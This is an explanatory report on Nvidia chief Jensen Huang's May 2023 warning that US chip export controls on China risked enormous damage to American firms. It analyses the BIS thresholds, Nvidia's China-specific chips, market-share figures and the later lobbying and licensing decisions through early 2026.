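# Jensen Huang's May 2023 warning that chip curbs on China risked "enormous damage" to US technology firms

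## What US rules was Huang objecting to in May 2023?

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the Californian company that designs most of the chips used to train and run AI systems. In an interview published by the Financial Times on 24 May 2023, he said that losing the Chinese market would do "enormous damage to American companies". He was objecting to US export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a licence for it. The Commerce Department had imposed these controls on advanced chips between August and October 2022. They limited the chips' performance, but Nvidia could still sell AI chips in China, and by the time of the interview it had products that met the limit.

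Nvidia made its name with graphics processing units (GPUs) for video games. A GPU does many simple calculations at once, as drawing a three-dimensional scene requires. In the early 2010s, researchers discovered that training a neural network requires this too. In its annual report for the year to 29 January 2023, Nvidia reported sales of $15.0 billion for data centres and $9.1 billion for gaming, out of a total of $27.0 billion (NVIDIA, 2023). The company also supplies CUDA, the software programmers use to run computations on its GPUs, and counted four million developers using it.

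OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and demand for these chips climbed. In a May 2023 letter to shareholders, Huang called ChatGPT the "iPhone moment" for AI and explained that a large language model, the kind of system behind it, needs thousands of GPUs working together over high-speed connections. US officials wrote their rules with this in mind, and considered the links between chips as well as the chips themselves. The products that concerned them most were the A100, which according to SiliconANGLE (2022) came out in 2020 with more than 50 billion transistors, and its successor, the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in the autumn of 2022. NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2022), a stock-market filing from November 2022, reported that Microsoft and Oracle were each installing tens of thousands of Nvidia GPUs, including both models.

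### The August 2022 letters

The first restriction came on 26 August 2022, when the US government privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the A100 and the forthcoming H100 to China, including Hong Kong, or to Russia. Nvidia disclosed this to investors five days later. According to an extract from the disclosure in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, the order also covered complete computers containing either chip, and any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 both in peak performance and in the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Officials told the company that the products might go to, or end up with, a "military end use" or "military end user". Nvidia's rival AMD reported a similar order, according to Fortune (2022).

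Trade lawyers call this kind of order an "is informed" letter. According to the US law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022), the power to issue one comes from section 744.21 of the Export Administration Regulations. That section lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, impose a licence requirement on a particular company if it sees an unacceptable risk of military use. BIS rarely uses this power. Firms that built servers around the same chips had received no letters, and some asked BIS that October how the rules applied to them. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, the text of a BIS briefing, Kendler (2022) declined to comment on whether any specific letter existed and said the October rule now applied.

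Nvidia estimated that the order put up to $400 million of sales at risk, Fortune reported. If all of that had fallen in the quarter to 30 October, it would have equalled about 7% of Nvidia's $5.93 billion revenue for the quarter. On the *NVDA Q3 2023 Earnings Call* in November 2022, Nvidia told analysts that the restrictions had reduced revenue but that sales of alternative products in China had largely made up the difference. Jon Peddie Research, which follows the graphics industry, noted that weakness in China had still held back data-centre growth. The quarter ended about nine weeks after the letter, so this was a fast recovery for a company that had just lost the right to sell its two best products to a major market.

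Many accounts conflate the letter with the much larger rule that BIS issued on 7 October, six weeks after the A100 and H100 began to need licences. The October rule mattered to Nvidia mainly because it published a numerical threshold that applied to every company and that engineers could design chips to stay below.

### How the October 2022 controls worked

The rule had two halves. One restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the computers that contain them, and took effect on 21 October. The other restricted the tools for making such chips. For the first half, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created a new entry on the US control list, numbered 3A090. A chip fell under it only if it met both of these conditions:

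- **Data transfer:** the chip can exchange 600 gigabytes a second or more with other chips, adding up all its inputs and outputs in both directions. Traffic with volatile memory, the working memory that sits beside the processor, does not count.
- **Computing performance:** the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions (TOPS), multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, comes to 4,800 or more across all its processing units.

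Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. AI chips process shorter, less precise numbers faster than longer ones, so a limit on operations alone would have meant something different for each format. In BIS's example, 300 trillion operations a second at 16 bits and 600 trillion at 8 bits both yield 4,800. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score counts. The calculation uses the theoretical maximum with every part of the chip running, and it uses figures for "dense" data rather than the higher ones that manufacturers quote for data full of zeros that the chip can skip.

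A company could apply for a licence to sell China a chip that exceeded both thresholds, but BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, which in practice was close to a ban. NVIDIA (2024) stated in its annual report the following year that it had received no licences to ship its restricted products to China.

The rule also covered chips made outside the United States. This was essential because Nvidia designs its chips but pays other firms, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan, to make them, so an A100 sold to a buyer in Shanghai might never enter the United States. BIS used a "foreign direct product" rule, which extends US jurisdiction to a foreign-made chip above the thresholds if the chip, or the plant that produced it, was made with certain US technology or software. Kendler confirmed that the same provision covered Chinese designs, so a Chinese company could not avoid the limits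 by designing its own equivalent of the A100 and ordering it from a foreign factory that relied on that US technology.

A separate provision covered chips destined for supercomputers in China. BIS defined a supercomputer as a system capable of at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. A seller who knew that a chip would go into such a machine in China could need a licence even if the chip fell below the 3A090 thresholds. BIS also tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations already on its Entity List blacklist, among them the national supercomputing centres and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.

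### How the A800 stayed outside the rule

The licence requirement applied only to chips that met both conditions, as Nvidia's A100 did. Nvidia's published specifications for the A100 give 312 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, on dense data, and a 600-gigabyte-a-second link to other GPUs. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, only 4% over the computing threshold, and the link alone reaches the transfer threshold.

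The A800, the version Nvidia made for China, kept the same 312 trillion operations a second and therefore the same score of 4,992. But Nvidia cut the link between GPUs to 400 gigabytes a second. Adding 64 for the chip's connection to its host computer gave a total of 464, below the threshold of 600. The A800 therefore exceeded only one of the two thresholds and needed no licence under 3A090. Nvidia modified the H100 in much the same way to produce the H800, cutting the link from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 and leaving 16-bit performance about three times that of the A100. In its report for the quarter to 30 April 2023, NVIDIA (2023) confirmed that it had sold such alternatives in China that were not subject to the licence requirements.

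An A800 ran as fast as an A100 on tasks that fit on one GPU. Training a large language model spreads the work over many GPUs that must keep exchanging results, so a slower link between them slows the work, though good software can hide some of the delay. The restriction therefore mainly affected the large-scale training that most worried US officials, but customers could offset part of the slowdown by buying more chips. This left a large gap in a rule meant to limit China's ability to develop advanced AI. BIS closed it in October 2023, five months after the interview, with new thresholds that covered both the A800 and the H800.

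### The government's case

BIS justified the controls on national security and foreign policy grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to improve the speed and accuracy of military decisions, planning and logistics, and to run autonomous military systems. It also cited the design and testing of nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and the surveillance of Chinese citizens without regard for their basic rights. It noted that China had said it intended to lead the world in AI by 2030.

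The argument for restricting sales even to ordinary companies rested on "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's strategy of removing barriers between civilian research and the armed forces. If a chip sold to an internet company or a university can easily end up in a weapons laboratory, a customer's promise of peaceful use offers little assurance, and older controls that depended on the exporter knowing about a military purpose become much less effective. BIS chose to restrict chips based on their capabilities, regardless of the buyer.

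BIS had its strongest evidence on supercomputers. It cited a 2015 finding that China's National University of Defense Technology had used American processors to build the Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which US officials believed were being used for nuclear explosive work. The rule was meant to prevent this kind of harm, but the case involved a military university and state computing centres, not the commercial cloud and internet companies that Nvidia most wanted as customers. For those buyers, BIS argued mainly from the risk of diversion.

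Kendler also gave a broader aim. She cited Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, who had argued in September 2022 that the United States should no longer try merely to stay ahead of its competitors in foundational technologies such as advanced chips, but should keep "as large of a lead as possible". On that view, the government has a reason to block even sales to harmless customers, because those sales help China catch up. Kendler nonetheless maintained that BIS had drawn the measures narrowly and that they would affect commerce as little as possible.

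The restrictions on chipmaking tools followed the same reasoning. They applied to Chinese factories that could produce advanced logic chips (16 or 14 nanometres and below, with modern transistor designs) or memory chips beyond set limits. BIS stated that China's ability to produce such chips at home would run against US interests. Officials had thus foreseen that China, if cut off from Nvidia, would try to replace foreign products with its own, and they tried to obstruct this in the same document.

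### What Nvidia had at stake in China

Nvidia's filings show how much of its business was exposed. The shares below follow from its reported sales.

| Period | China, including Hong Kong | Total sales | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2021 | $3.89 billion | $16.68 billion | 23.3% |
| Year to January 2022 | $7.11 billion | $26.91 billion | 26.4% |
| Year to January 2023 | $5.79 billion | $26.97 billion | 21.4% |
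| Quarter to April 2023 | $1.59 billion | $7.19 billion | 22.1% |

The drop of $1.3 billion in the year to January 2023 is a poor measure of what the controls cost Nvidia. They applied for only the last five months of that year, and Nvidia had replaced much of the lost trade. Its worldwide gaming sales also fell by 27% that year, which it attributed partly to Covid-19 disruption in China.

Nvidia also notes that it assigns each sale to the place where it sends the invoice, which may not be where the chip ends up. Many large cloud and internet companies buy Nvidia's chips through firms that assemble servers. If a Chinese company ordered servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer, the GPUs inside them would count as sales to Taiwan, which accounted for another $7.0 billion in the year to January 2023. The China figure can also be too high, because a distributor in Hong Kong may take the invoice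 and ship the goods to a third country. The 21.4% share is therefore a reasonable guide to the scale of the China business, but it does not measure how many Nvidia chips were running there.

The figure also does not isolate AI chips, since it includes the gaming cards that the 2022 rules did not restrict. Fortune (2023) gave a closer figure in November 2023, reporting Nvidia's statement that China and other destinations under the controls had accounted for about a quarter of data-centre revenue. If that proportion held in the quarter to April 2023, it would amount to roughly $1.1 billion, or 15% of all Nvidia's sales. China alone would account for somewhat less.

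Nvidia was still selling the A800 and H800 in China when Huang spoke. On the day the interview appeared, NVIDIA (2023) announced record quarterly data-centre revenue of $4.28 billion and forecast total sales of $11 billion for the next quarter, about 50% more than in the quarter just ended. In its quarterly report, Nvidia warned that further changes to US rules could shut it out of all or part of the Chinese market, and that Beijing might impose its own restrictions.

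## What did Huang tell the Financial Times, and how strong were his arguments?

Huang argued in the interview that American companies could not replace the Chinese market, that China would build its own chips if it could not buy them, and that losing Chinese orders would undermine the US effort to build more chip factories. He concluded that lawmakers should be "thoughtful" before adding to the rules. JW Insights, a Chinese news service for the semiconductor industry, carried a full account the next day.

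Huang warned of "enormous damage to American companies" if they could no longer do business with China, a narrower claim than many reports suggested. The condition is the newspaper's paraphrase, but it fits what Huang had just said about being deprived of China: "There is no other China, there is only one China." He was describing the loss of the whole market, which had not happened. His complaint about the rules already in force was milder. He said they had left Nvidia with "our hands tied behind our back", unable to sell its best chips in one of its biggest markets.

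The Financial Times itself helped blur this. Its opening, as JW Insights relayed it, attached "enormous damage" to the "escalating battle over chips" between Washington and Beijing. The Washington Examiner's *US-China chip war risks ‘enormous damage’ to tech industry, Nvidia CEO says* (2023) began with the harm that existing restrictions could do and mentioned the loss of the market only later. *Nvidia CEO warns chip war would cause 'enormous damage' to U.S. tech* (2023), from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, took the same line. Gordon's Fortune article, *Nvidia surges past $900B market value after forecast surprise* (2023), was more careful and described damage if the trade in chips stopped. Nvidia's strong sales in 2023 count against a claim that the October 2022 controls were ruinous, but they are much less useful for judging how much damage a complete break would do.

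### Is China a third of the market?

Huang put China at roughly one-third of the US technology industry's market. He gave no source in the reported remarks, but the number is close to China's share of US chip companies' sales, which the Semiconductor Industry Association's *State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2023) put at 36%. That report came out in August, too late for Huang to have quoted it, but an undated factsheet from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put the 2019 figure at $70.5 billion, or about 37%. Neither figure covers software, cloud services or the rest of what people usually mean by the technology industry.

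Even for chips, China's share depends on how sales are counted. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *2023 Factbook* (2023) valued the Chinese market at $180.5 billion in 2022, or 31% of the world total. That figure counts sales to electronics makers, who then ship finished products around the world, so an American chip that a factory in China puts into a laptop for a buyer in Ohio counts as a sale to China. *Recent Developments in Global Semiconductor Industry* (Jones and Lotze, 2023), a briefing by two US International Trade Commission staff members, found that China took 32% of chip sales but only 24% of final consumption, slightly less than the United States.

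A third method classifies sales by who owns the customer. Using this method, Varas and Varadarajan (2020) estimated that Chinese device makers provided $49 billion of US chip firms' $226 billion revenue in 2018. The industry association commissioned their Boston Consulting Group study, *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*.

| What the figure counts | China's share | Source |
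|---|---|---|
| US chip firms' sales, 2019 | 37% | U.S. Chamber of Commerce |
| US chip firms' sales, as published in 2023 | 36% | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| All chip sales worldwide, 2022 | 31% | Semiconductor Industry Association |
| Final consumption of chips inside electronic goods | 24% | Jones and Lotze |
| US chip firms' sales to Chinese device makers, 2018 | 22% | Varas and Varadarajan |
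| Nvidia's sales, year to January 2023 | 21% | Nvidia's annual report |

The share of US chip firms' revenue at risk depends on which sales are banned. A ban on all sales into China would initially hit about a third of it, although some would return as foreign brands moved assembly to other countries. A ban on sales to Chinese companies alone would put closer to 22% at risk. Huang chose a figure from the top of this range and applied it to a larger industry than the chip industry.

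He also claimed that nobody could replace the Chinese market. If China buys 33 of every 100 units that US firms sell and those sales disappear, sales elsewhere must grow by 33/67, or 49%, to restore the total. If the loss is 22 units, the remaining 78 must grow by only 28%. US chip firms' sales grew by an average of 6.7% a year between 2001 and 2022. At that pace, filling the larger gap would take about six years and the smaller one about four. "Cannot be replaced" is therefore too strong over ten years, but reasonable for a company planning the next two or three. Even after six years, the firms would only have returned to their original sales, without the growth they would otherwise have had.

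### What Nvidia's own forecast could show

After the stock market closed on the day the article ran, NVIDIA forecast revenue of $11.0 billion for the next quarter, 53% more than the $7.19 billion of the quarter just ended. That increase is slightly more than the 49% needed to fill a gap of one-third. Gordon reported that the forecast was more than 50% above what analysts had expected. The shares rose by almost 25% in after-hours trading, which would lift the company's market value from $755 billion to over $940 billion.

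This was strong evidence that losing China would not be a disaster for Nvidia itself. If China had kept its share of about 22% of sales in the forecast quarter and Nvidia had lost all of it, the company would still have sold about $8.6 billion, more than in the previous quarter. Nvidia was also increasing supply to meet "surging demand", so it could probably have sold many of the chips meant for China to other customers.

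But Huang had spoken of American companies in general, and Nvidia was unusual among them. US chip firms sold $275 billion of chips in 2022, or about $69 billion a quarter. A third of that is $23 billion, six times the increase that Nvidia was forecasting. Most of the industry was not growing. The Semiconductor Industry Association cited a forecast that worldwide chip sales would fall by 10% in 2023, and Nvidia's own gaming revenue was down 38% from a year earlier. Some of Nvidia's gains may also have come at the expense of other US chipmakers. In the results announcement, Huang predicted that a trillion dollars' worth of data centres would move from general-purpose computing to the accelerated computing that Nvidia sells. That would hurt companies that make general-purpose processors, whether or not they could sell to China.

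### Would China build its own chips?

"If [China] can't buy from … the United States, they'll just build it themselves," Huang said, adding that Chinese companies had already begun to develop rivals to Nvidia's processors. His argument holds only if China can make adequate substitutes and would be less likely to make them, or would make them more slowly, while American chips remain on sale.

Huang's "just" understated how hard it would be for China to make its own chips. Varas and Varadarajan found that Chinese chip firms met only 14% of domestic demand. Chinese buyers had established suppliers outside the United States for 73% of the chips they needed, but many of those suppliers were South Korean, Taiwanese, Japanese or European. In the study's model of a complete break between the two countries, US firms lost 18 percentage points of the world market, of which Chinese and South Korean firms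 gained only seven each. So for much of the market, a Chinese company that could not buy American chips would first buy from another foreign supplier.

GPUs belonged to the remaining 27%, where no established alternative existed. According to the study, Chinese companies would probably design specialised chips instead, and some were already doing so for AI. A complete break would cut those companies off from American design tools, but the analysis assumed that Asian and European suppliers could still use American tools and serve Chinese customers. The October 2022 controls had since undercut that assumption for powerful AI chips, and had restricted the tools for advanced factories in China. Chinese substitutes for Nvidia's best chips were therefore harder to produce in 2023 than the study had anticipated in 2020. Zhang, in *Tech war*, a report for the South China Morning Post, wrote that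 Chinese customers were still buying from Nvidia because they had few alternatives, and that in April Tencent's cloud business had launched servers that used the H800 to train large models.

The second premise is harder to test. The Chinese government wanted its own chip industry well before the controls. Its "Made in China 2025" plan set a target of 70% self-sufficiency, and Varas and Varadarajan expected the plan alone to achieve 25% to 40% by 2025. Some import substitution was coming anyway, so Huang could not fairly blame all of it on Washington. But a private internet company has little reason to accept a slower chip and rewrite its software while it can still order from Nvidia. If it loses that option, it becomes a paying customer for Nvidia's Chinese rival, which can spend the money on a better product. The controls plausibly sped up substitution in this way, but nobody in May 2023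 could say by how much.

Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, began from similar facts and drew the opposite conclusion. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, on 30 May, Rubio (2023) complained that Nvidia was making downgraded chips to "skirt the rule". He wrote that these chips were slower and more expensive to use, but still better than Chinese products, so Chinese users could keep working on AI. Rubio's concern was that sales would give Chinese AI developers more computing power, whereas Huang feared that a ban would send customers to Chinese chipmakers. Both could be right, so the choice depends on whether one fears Chinese AI in the next few years more than a strong Chinese chip industry later, and on how long Chinese substitutes will take to develop.

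### Would the United States be "swimming in fabs"?

Huang's most original argument concerned the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law under which the government was paying companies to build chip factories, or fabs, in the United States. He said blocking access to China would "cut the Chips Act off at the knee". If the American technology industry needed one-third less capacity, he argued, nobody would need American fabs and "we will be swimming in fabs". This argument holds only if lost sales lead to idle capacity of about the same size, the idle capacity is in the United States, and growth elsewhere does not absorb it.

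A rough projection helps with the last of these. The Semiconductor Industry Association thought worldwide chip sales could reach $1 trillion by 2030, up from $574 billion in 2022. If US firms kept their share, their sales would rise from $275 billion to about $480 billion. Losing a third of that would leave about $320 billion, still 16% above the 2022 level. The industry would still need some new capacity, so "no one" is an exaggeration. But more than three-quarters of the expected growth would be gone, and companies were planning new fabs to serve that growth. Huang's point about the scale of the problem was reasonable if the whole Chinese market disappeared.

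The premise about location is weaker. According to Jones and Lotze, the Americas had 11% of the world's chipmaking capacity at the end of 2021, while Taiwan had 92% of the capacity for the most advanced logic chips. Nvidia's own processors come mainly from Taiwan, so if Nvidia lost its Chinese orders, the first production lines to go idle would be there. Sales are also a poor measure of capacity. An AI chip sells for far more than a simple chip of the same size, so losing a billion dollars in AI chip sales frees less factory space than losing a billion dollars in simple chip sales.

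Congress passed the CHIPS Act to increase chip production at home for reasons of security and supply, which would still apply in a global glut. But a glut would make the policy more expensive. The Semiconductor Industry Association described the subsidies and the 25% tax credit as ways to narrow the cost gap between building in the United States and building abroad. When fabs everywhere are short of work, customers can bargain for the lowest prices, and a company may delay a new American plant even with a grant.

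The industry had a better version of this argument. Chip companies pay for research and new plants out of their sales, so losing a large market leaves them less to invest. Varas and Varadarajan estimated that a complete ban would cost US chip firms 37% of their revenue, reduce their research spending by at least 30% and cut their capital spending by $13 billion a year. This 37% has a different basis from the Chamber of Commerce's figure. About three-quarters of the loss would come directly from lost customers, and the rest from the effects of weaker research on later sales. The estimate depends on the assumption that firms would cut research at least in line with revenue, and the industry paid for the study. The think tank CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling* repeated the estimate but described a complete ban as unlikely in the immediate term.

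### The request for "thoughtful" rules

Huang's conclusion was modest. In the published remarks, he did not ask Washington to repeal the controls, and few people would defend thoughtless regulation. But his figures described the loss of all trade with China, while officials were considering only whether to tighten limits on AI chips. That put at risk up to about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, or about $1.1 billion in the quarter to April 2023, which is serious for one company but very small compared with a third of an industry. He also gave the costs of restriction without weighing them against the military risks that BIS had cited, so even a reader who accepted every figure could not tell from the interview whether a given rule was worthwhile.

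Even a small rule could lead to a large loss if the dispute escalated, and Beijing gave an example within days of Huang's interview. On 21 May, three days before the article appeared, the Cyberspace Administration of China warned operators of key infrastructure not to buy chips from Micron, a memory-chip maker based in Idaho. Fortune (2023) reported that the regulator had found "relatively serious" risks in a review announced in March. The Chinese foreign ministry defended the review as lawful, according to McDonald (2023), but analysts quoted by Gordon saw it as retaliation against the US controls. Micron had lost Chinese customers without any new US rule. Shares in Chinese chipmakers rose on hopes that they would replace foreign suppliers, and South Korea signalled that it would not stop Samsung and SK Hynix from taking Micron's sales.

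The restriction covered one company and one class of buyer, so it fell far short of the closed market that Huang had described. But it made his scenario easier to imagine and showed that Washington did not fully control how much of the market US companies would lose.

### The response in Beijing and Washington

Chinese officials and media welcomed the argument. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on May 26, 2023* (2023), a reporter from the state broadcaster CCTV cited Nvidia's chief executive as one of two business leaders who had called the Chinese market irreplaceable. Three weeks earlier, in China Daily's *Decoupling from China serves no party's interest* (2023), Mao had made similar use of the US chip industry's views when she responded to the head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, who had called China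 "our biggest market".

No US official appears to have answered Huang directly in May or June 2023. On 27 May, Raimondo called China's action against Micron "plain and simple, economic coercion" and promised that the United States would not tolerate it. Rubio named Nvidia in his letter three days later but did not mention the interview. On 1 June, Michael McCaul and Mike Gallagher, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, also wrote to Raimondo. In their letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), they argued that the Micron ban should "invigorate" US export controls and asked her to keep Japanese and South Korean firms from filling the gap. They thus treated Chinese pressure on an American company as a reason to tighten controls, whereas Huang had treated the danger of losing the Chinese market as a reason for restraint.

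By the end of June, newspapers were reporting that the administration planned tighter limits on AI chips. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, responded with a more careful version of Huang's warning. TechNode (2023) reported that she expected no immediate impact, but a "permanent loss of opportunities for US industry" over the long term if the government banned sales of data-centre GPUs to China. She discussed only the products that the new rules would cover and made no claim about a third of the technology industry.

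## How did the warning fit into Nvidia's campaign on export policy?

The May 2023 interview came early in Nvidia's campaign against the controls, but the industry had already objected to them. In October 2022 the Semiconductor Industry Association accepted the aim of the new rule but asked officials to apply it narrowly, to limit the harm to American innovation. Nvidia had mostly been reassuring. In September 2022, a few weeks after the letter about the A100 and H100, Huang told reporters that the limits still left the company plenty of room in China. The May interview seems to have been his first prominent attack on the policy. By then Nvidia had more to lose from a new rule than from the old one, because it had built a business on chips designed to stay within the 2022 limits.

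### The July 2023 meetings and the October rule

On 17 July 2023, Huang, Pat Gelsinger of Intel and Cristiano Amon of Qualcomm met senior Biden officials in Washington, including Raimondo, Sullivan and Secretary of State Antony Blinken. The Semiconductor Industry Association published a statement the same day criticising "overly broad, ambiguous, and at times unilateral restrictions" and asking the administration to hold off on new ones until it had consulted the industry more fully. It also argued that chip companies needed the Chinese market for the CHIPS Act to succeed. Huang had made the same point about fabs in stronger language.

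Intel and Qualcomm earned most of their Chinese revenue from processors for computers and phones, which the AI chip limits did not cover. Their presence supported Huang's claim to speak for American companies generally, although the rule under discussion mainly threatened Nvidia.

BIS issued that rule exactly three months later. It dropped the data-transfer test, which had kept Nvidia's China-specific chips outside the 2022 limits. Any chip with a computing score of 4,800 or more now needed a licence, however slowly it transferred data, so Nvidia could no longer sell the A800 or the H800 in China without one.

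A company might still have sold China a larger number of smaller chips, each scoring below 4,800. To prevent this, BIS added a measure called performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. For chips meant for data centres, the new limits worked as follows:

- **Full restriction:** a score of at least 4,800, or a score of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92.
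- **Notification first:** a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a score of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The seller had to notify BIS, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence.

BIS exempted gaming chips below 4,800. It also extended the controls to more than 40 other countries and to the foreign branches of companies headquartered in China, so that buyers could not place orders elsewhere.

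Nvidia's next China-specific chip, the H20, fitted the new limits as closely as the A800 had fitted the old ones. It performs 148 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, which gives it a score of 2,368, just under 2,400. Dividing that score by the chip's area of about 814 square millimetres gives a density of 2.9, below the 3.2 limit for that score. Since BIS no longer counted data transfer, Nvidia could restore the 900-gigabyte-a-second link it had cut from the H800.

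The H20 was much weaker than the H800 for training. It was better suited to running a trained language model, because generating text requires reading the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, and the H20's memory was faster than the H100's. The October rule set no limit on memory speed.

Huang's warning therefore failed in its immediate purpose. BIS removed the two products he most needed to protect from the Chinese market, and the July meetings did not visibly soften the main limits. Nvidia also weakened his case by saying it expected no meaningful near-term effect on its results, given demand elsewhere.

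For the rest of 2023, Huang was more conciliatory. At a New York Times conference in late November, he accepted that national security mattered and said Nvidia would return to China with new chips that complied with the rules. He repeated the plan in Singapore a week later. Between the two appearances, Raimondo warned companies that if they redesigned a chip around a limit to give China AI capability, she would control it "the very next day".

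### What Nvidia spent on lobbying

Nvidia was spending very little on federal lobbying when it made this early case. Legis1, a site that tracks Congress, counted $5.31 million in Nvidia's lobbying disclosures from 2015 to the third quarter of 2025, including $3.46 million in the first three quarters of 2025. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, citing Bloomberg, put the whole of 2025 at $4.9 million, seven times the 2024 amount, which implies about $0.7 million for 2024. Subtracting that and Legis1's 2025 figure from its total leaves roughly $1.2 million for 2015 to 2023, or about $130,000 a year.

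| Period | Nvidia's reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| 2015 to 2023, combined | about $1.2 million |
| 2024 | about $0.7 million |
| First half of 2025 | $1.6 million |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $1.9 million |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | about $1.4 million |
| **All of 2025** | **$4.9 million** |

The half-year figure comes from Issue One, a campaign group that monitors money in politics, and the third-quarter figure from Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). The data company Quiver Quantitative reported $1.44 million for the fourth quarter. The three amounts add up to the annual total.

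Even in 2025, Nvidia spent less than a fifth of the $26.3 million Meta spent. Nvidia's totals also cover every subject it lobbied on, including energy and quantum computing. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) gave a much higher figure for a campaign led by the company's general counsel, Tim Teter. The 2025 filings account for less than half of that $10 million, so the rest must come from 2026 or from spending outside those reports. According to CBS's sources, Teter spoke to government officials several times a day.

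### The H20: a ban, a reversal and a payment

Nvidia changed its tone in January 2025, when the outgoing Biden administration announced the "AI diffusion" rule, which would have limited exports of AI chips to most of the world. Nvidia publicly called the rule misguided and said it would squander America's technological advantage. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

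The new administration was at first stricter on China than the old one. In early April, Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. On 9 April, the broadcaster NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after the dinner. But that same day, officials told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Their order also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory speed or its links to other chips, the two features the October 2023 rule had not restricted.

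Huang's criticism now went well beyond the 2023 interview. Fortune (2025) reported that at a trade show in Taipei in May, he called the export control "a failure" and argued that it had given Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy, and the government support" to develop faster. In 2023 he had predicted that China would build its own chips, and he now presented this as fact and blamed Washington for it. On an earnings call later that month, he said that shielding Chinese chipmakers from American competition "only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position".

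In July, days after Huang met Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to license the H20 after all. In August, Trump disclosed that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the licensed sales. He said he had asked for 20% and Huang had talked him down. The arrangement's legal basis was uncertain because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. When Nvidia reported to investors later that month, the government had still not published a regulation implementing the arrangement.

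### The fight in Congress

Nvidia put much of its effort into stopping new legislation. A president can reverse a licensing decision in a day, but a statute would bind him too. Nvidia's filing for the last quarter of 2025, reproduced by Quiver Quantitative, listed the Chip Security Act and the annual defence bill. The Chip Security Act would require makers of advanced chips to build in a way to verify the chips' location. Nvidia argued that mandatory controls inside its hardware would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit.

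The Senate's version of the defence bill threatened Nvidia more directly. It contained the GAIN AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China. The act's sponsors included the Republican Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren. Nvidia replied that the act would solve a problem that did not exist, because the company never deprived American customers to serve anyone else. In early December 2025, Huang told reporters in Washington that the act would do the country more harm than the diffusion rule. Congress left it out of the final defence bill that month. Nvidia cannot take all the credit, because the White House had also opposed the measure.

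In December 2026, after questioning Huang, the chairmen of two House committees were still urging Congress to pass export control legislation by the end of the year, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

### The H200 and the January 2026 rule

Nvidia's biggest gain came on 8 December 2025, when Trump announced that it could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. The government would receive 25% of the proceeds, which Trump called a tariff, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The label mattered because the United States bans taxes on exports. The government would instead charge a 25% tariff when chips made in Taiwan entered the United States on their way to China.

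The H200 is an H100 with larger and faster memory, so Washington had agreed to license a better version of a chip it had barred from China in August 2022.

| Chip | Computing score | Link between GPUs (gigabytes a second) | US treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
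| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Licence needed from April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licences considered case by case from January 2026 |

BIS put the decision into a rule in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that scored below 21,000 and had a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 was well below both limits, while AMD's MI325X only just met the first, with about 20,900. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips scored around 36,000 and still did not qualify. An exporter had to show that American customers had enough supply, and it could ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China as to the United States. The chips also had to undergo independent testing in the United States.

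### Lobbying or trade bargaining?

Huang had argued for these outcomes and then obtained several of them, though his lobbying may not have been the reason. He did have access to the administration. In sworn testimony to the House in December 2026, he named Trump and the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as his two main contacts there. He said he had spoken to Trump a handful of times over a year, usually by phone and alone (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony*). He also acknowledged direct contact with senior Chinese officials, but denied that they had asked him to lobby against the controls.

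But the timing of the main decisions also fitted the US-China trade talks. Lutnick tied the return of the H20 in July 2025 to a deal under which China would resume exporting rare-earth magnets. By October, Fortune (2025) was describing Nvidia's processors as "political bargaining chips" in the trade war. ABC News traced the easing on the H200 to Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in South Korea that month. Trump said the two had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips there. When he announced the H200 decision, he said he had already told Xi about it.

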